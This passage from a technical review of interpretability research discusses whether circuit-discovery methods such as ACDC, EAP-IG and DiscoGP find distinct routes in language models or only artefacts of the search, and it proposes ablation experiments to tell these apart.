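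When Chen, Jin and colleagues tested EAP by changing only the names in the prompts, the circuits again differed. But these circuits did the task poorly, so they are weak evidence about faithful circuits. The DiscoGP results were similar in Pythia-160M, although average accuracy on the indirect-object task was only about 80%.

### Whether the circuits are separate routes

Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a model has several mechanisms for one task, all active in normal operation, unlike the backup heads that respond to damage. But removing either of the two indirect-object circuits left the model choosing the right name about 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. If the circuits were independent, removing one should have left the other working.

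Removing one circuit removes only 96 of the other's edges. Either some of those 96 are essential, or the other circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. The completeness term also favours this outcome, because it rewards choosing edges whose removal breaks the task.

A much smaller circuit shows that success in isolation can be misleading. The researchers intersected the circuits they had found, searched within the intersection, and found a circuit with three edges: from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. On its own, this circuit chose the right name on 86.7% of prompts.

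Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. In the three-edge circuit, nothing enters its queries or keys, so it presumably attends to all positions equally. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would suppress "John" more, which gives the right answer, "Mary". If this is how the circuit works, it solves the task with a head that normally lowers the logit of the right answer.

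In the full model, cutting any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. Chen, Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that no single edge is essential. But the large drop after the second cut is puzzling, because the edges form a single chain that one cut already breaks. The damage must involve other signals that these edges carry or that other components send in response to the cuts.

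When the researchers excluded all three edges from the search, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80% on the mixed prompts. They found accurate circuits when they searched separately on prompts that name the subject first and prompts that name the indirect object first. However, these circuits may perform a simpler task, because the order of the names is fixed in each search. If the indirect object always comes first, a circuit can succeed by copying the first name, without detecting which name occurs twice.

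The paper also gives a mathematical argument that models will have many circuits for the same task. Suppose each component adds a fixed amount to the output scores, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its components' effects. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, some circuits must give almost the same output. When the right answer leads by a wide enough margin, the small difference between these circuits' outputs won't change the answer.

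The argument is weaker than it sounds. If D is the number of scores the circuits must match over all test prompts, the proof allows for at least 2^D different outputs. The proof treats circuits as sets of components, and GPT-2 small has 156 components, so there are at most 2^156 circuits. The guarantee requires more circuits than outputs, so it can cover at most 155 scores. Counting individual edges would raise this limit considerably. More seriously, the proof shows only that two circuits match each other and assumes that they also match the full model.

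### One copying task and 75 circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation. They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model had to predict the target word next.

The words came from four frequency bands in the Pythia models' training text. A fifth condition, the control, mixed the bands in proportion to their natural frequency. Running ACDC on three sets of prompts per condition in five models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

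In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared 36.6% of the edges in either one, but circuits from the same band shared only 38.5%. The low overlap between bands therefore does not by itself show that the model copies rare and common words differently. Across the models, the two kinds of overlap differed by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points, which was statistically reliable but tiny compared with the variation between repeated searches.

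The circuits also worked on each other's prompts. A circuit from one set of prompts did almost exactly as well on another set from the same band, with a ratio between 0.990 and 1.017. Keeping only the edges common to all five conditions reduced accuracy, but keeping those that appeared in at least three recovered at least 99% of the loss in all but the smallest model. Circuits generally transferred between bands too, with one sizeable exception in the largest model. There, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits for more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger circuits that ACDC finds for rare words.

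The researchers added each band's own edges to the edges common to all conditions to test whether they served that band in particular. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band the edges came from and by 0.733 on the others, while random edges added 0.010. However, these gains match the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuits, and the study finds that edges from only one condition add almost nothing, so the test seems to have included edges that several bands share. It is therefore stronger evidence that the circuits are interchangeable than that edges unique to one band have no special role.

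To check that the tests don't always find the same mechanism, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. Depending on a cue, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six models used different components for the two rules. In those models, circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. Adding one rule's edges didn't help with the other rule. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they differ this much.

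Swapping internal states between bands gave weaker evidence about how the model reaches its answer. In models above 70 million parameters, copying the residual stream at the final word from one prompt to another made the output follow the copied state at least 94% of the time, whichever bands the prompts came from. The researchers did this at the layer where it worked best, near the end of the network, where the answer has probably already formed. The result therefore shows mainly that the bands use the same format for the answer.

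A smaller test on subject–verb agreement was consistent with the main result. The added edges helped other bands 94–99% as much as they helped their own. Only one of the five models showed a statistically reliable advantage for a circuit's own band, and that advantage was 1.9 percentage points.

### Restoring components or restoring edges

How complete a circuit seems depends on what the test restores. If a circuit includes one of a head's 50 outgoing edges, evaluation by edge restores only that edge, while evaluation by source restores all 50.

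Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five conditions in two ways. Testing by edge restored only those edges, while testing by source also restored every other edge from the same components. Depending on the model, accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62 by edge and 0.51 to 0.99 by source. The gap grew from 0.22 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest, where accuracy was about one in eight by edge and almost perfect by source.

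The circuits may still share a mechanism despite the low score by edge, since edges common to three conditions were nearly sufficient. Counting only edges found in all five searches excludes any edge that was replaced by a substitute in even one search. At an OR gate, for example, small differences in the prompts can affect which input ACDC keeps.

Evaluation by source can also hide real differences between circuits. The two circuits for the indirect-object task in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* each include about 70% of the model's nodes but less than 4% of its edges. Restoring every edge from either circuit's nodes would restore most of the network, so the test could hardly distinguish the circuits.

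Bayat Makou and colleagues used corrupted activations as replacement values to find their circuits. When they used zeros instead, accuracy fell to near chance in the three largest models. DiscoGP's circuits have to work with zeros, so the two studies disagree partly because their circuits had to work with different replacement values.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit meant to explain a task should be much the same across prompts, and should matter more to that task than to others. Li and Subramani (2026) call these properties consistency and specificity. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, they tested both on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

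For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10% of units by attribution score as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these single-prompt circuits. They measured consistency as the average share of a single-prompt circuit that the task circuit covered. To measure specificity, they compared the accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit with the average loss when they removed the other tasks' circuits. They ran the analysis with attention heads and MLP layers as units, and again with single neurons.

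| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra damage to own task, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Extra damage to own task, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. One reason is that they shared many MLP layers, whose removal damages almost any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits under EAP-IG, and 14 were MLP layers. Addition was the exception, since removing the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

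Neuron circuits were specific but varied from prompt to prompt. The variation could come from noisy scores, but it could also be real. Two science questions about different facts may need different neurons, in which case a circuit averaged over both would omit neurons that each answer depends on. Li and Subramani tested features from sparse autoencoders in one model and found that they behaved much like neurons.

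The choice of search method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 at the component level, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. A researcher comparing circuits from different papers could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between mechanisms.

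### Routes that averages hide

Suppose a model uses three routes, each on a different third of the prompts. Each route appears in only a third of the single-prompt circuits, so a majority rule would discard all three. Adding up scores across prompts might keep all three, giving a circuit that the model never uses as a whole on any prompt.

Combining scores across token positions causes similar problems. Most automatic searches give each edge one score for the whole prompt. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals zero. An edge that scores 0.3 at each of ten positions totals 3 and ranks above an edge that scores 2 at a single crucial position.

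In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) compared rules for combining each edge's scores across positions, using the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Summing signed scores instead of absolute scores changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Taking the largest absolute score instead of the sum of absolute scores changed 17.5%. Keeping the same rule but using different subsets of the prompts changed less than 4%.

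One position-aware method treats a component at each token position as a separate node. It adds edges between positions for the queries, keys and values that an attention head uses to read earlier tokens. To score one of these edges, it corrupts a single query, key or value, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient there. On a year-completion task, the resulting circuits needed far fewer edges than circuits that ignore position to reach the same faithfulness.

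Positions are harder to compare across prompts of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model can create and apply the labels. The method sums signed scores within each span and then averages over prompts, so positive and negative scores can still partly cancel.

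In the copying experiment, ACDC made one decision about each edge for all positions, so the circuits would have transferred even if rare and common words used the same edge at different positions. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked how the importance of shared edges was spread over positions. This spread differed slightly more between bands than between repeated searches, but they did not search for circuits position by position.

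ACC++ avoids averaging across prompts by tracing one prompt at a time. Franco and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuits it identifies fall into families that depend on the sentence template. Circuits with different edges may still work in the same way, but a name mover can rely on different signals in different families, so even two circuits with the same heads may work differently.

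### Telling the explanations apart

There is some evidence of real redundancy besides the backup heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite two studies. In the first, Dutta and colleagues studied step-by-step reasoning in Llama-2 7B and found several parallel pathways that write the same answer, each using a different part of the text. In the second, Méloux and colleagues checked every possible circuit in small networks trained on logical functions and found many that made no errors. Because they checked every circuit, careless searching doesn't explain the second result. But it shows only that many circuits pass the test, and some of them may pass for reasons unrelated to how the whole network works.

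Circuits change with the order of heads, the random starting values or the loss even when the model and task stay the same, which is the best evidence that differences between circuits can be artefacts. The best evidence that models use different mechanisms on different inputs comes from the template families and the two-rule transformers, although researchers built those transformers to have two mechanisms.

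Bayat Makou and colleagues consider their own results direct evidence of unstable searches and of several valid circuits, but not of independent routes in the model. They say that showing the latter would require removing several circuits in a targeted way. For two circuits, A and B, such an experiment could go as follows:

1. Repeat each search on each kind of prompt, and keep the edges that most runs select.
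2. Test both circuits on all kinds of prompts, by edge and by position.
3. In the full model, corrupt the edges found only in A, then those found only in B, then both sets, while leaving the shared edges intact. Compare the damage with that from random sets of the same size.

| | Circuits on each other's prompts | Corrupting one set | Corrupting both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real redundancy | Work | Little damage | Task fails |
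| Artefact of search or evaluation | Work | Little damage | Little damage |
| Different mechanisms | Fail | Only one kind of prompt fails | Both kinds fail |

If the model fails the task only when both A and B are corrupted, B might have been active all along or might have taken over when A failed. Corrupting A while holding B's signals at their normal values would distinguish these cases. If the model still succeeds, B's normal signals were already enough for the task.

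Even then, A and B could be one route with a choice of edges at each stage, rather than two separate routes. Corrupting A's edges in the early layers and B's edges in the late layers would test this. If the routes were separate, both would be broken and the model would fail the task. If there were a choice at each stage, the signal could follow B's edges early on and A's later, and the model would still give the right answer.
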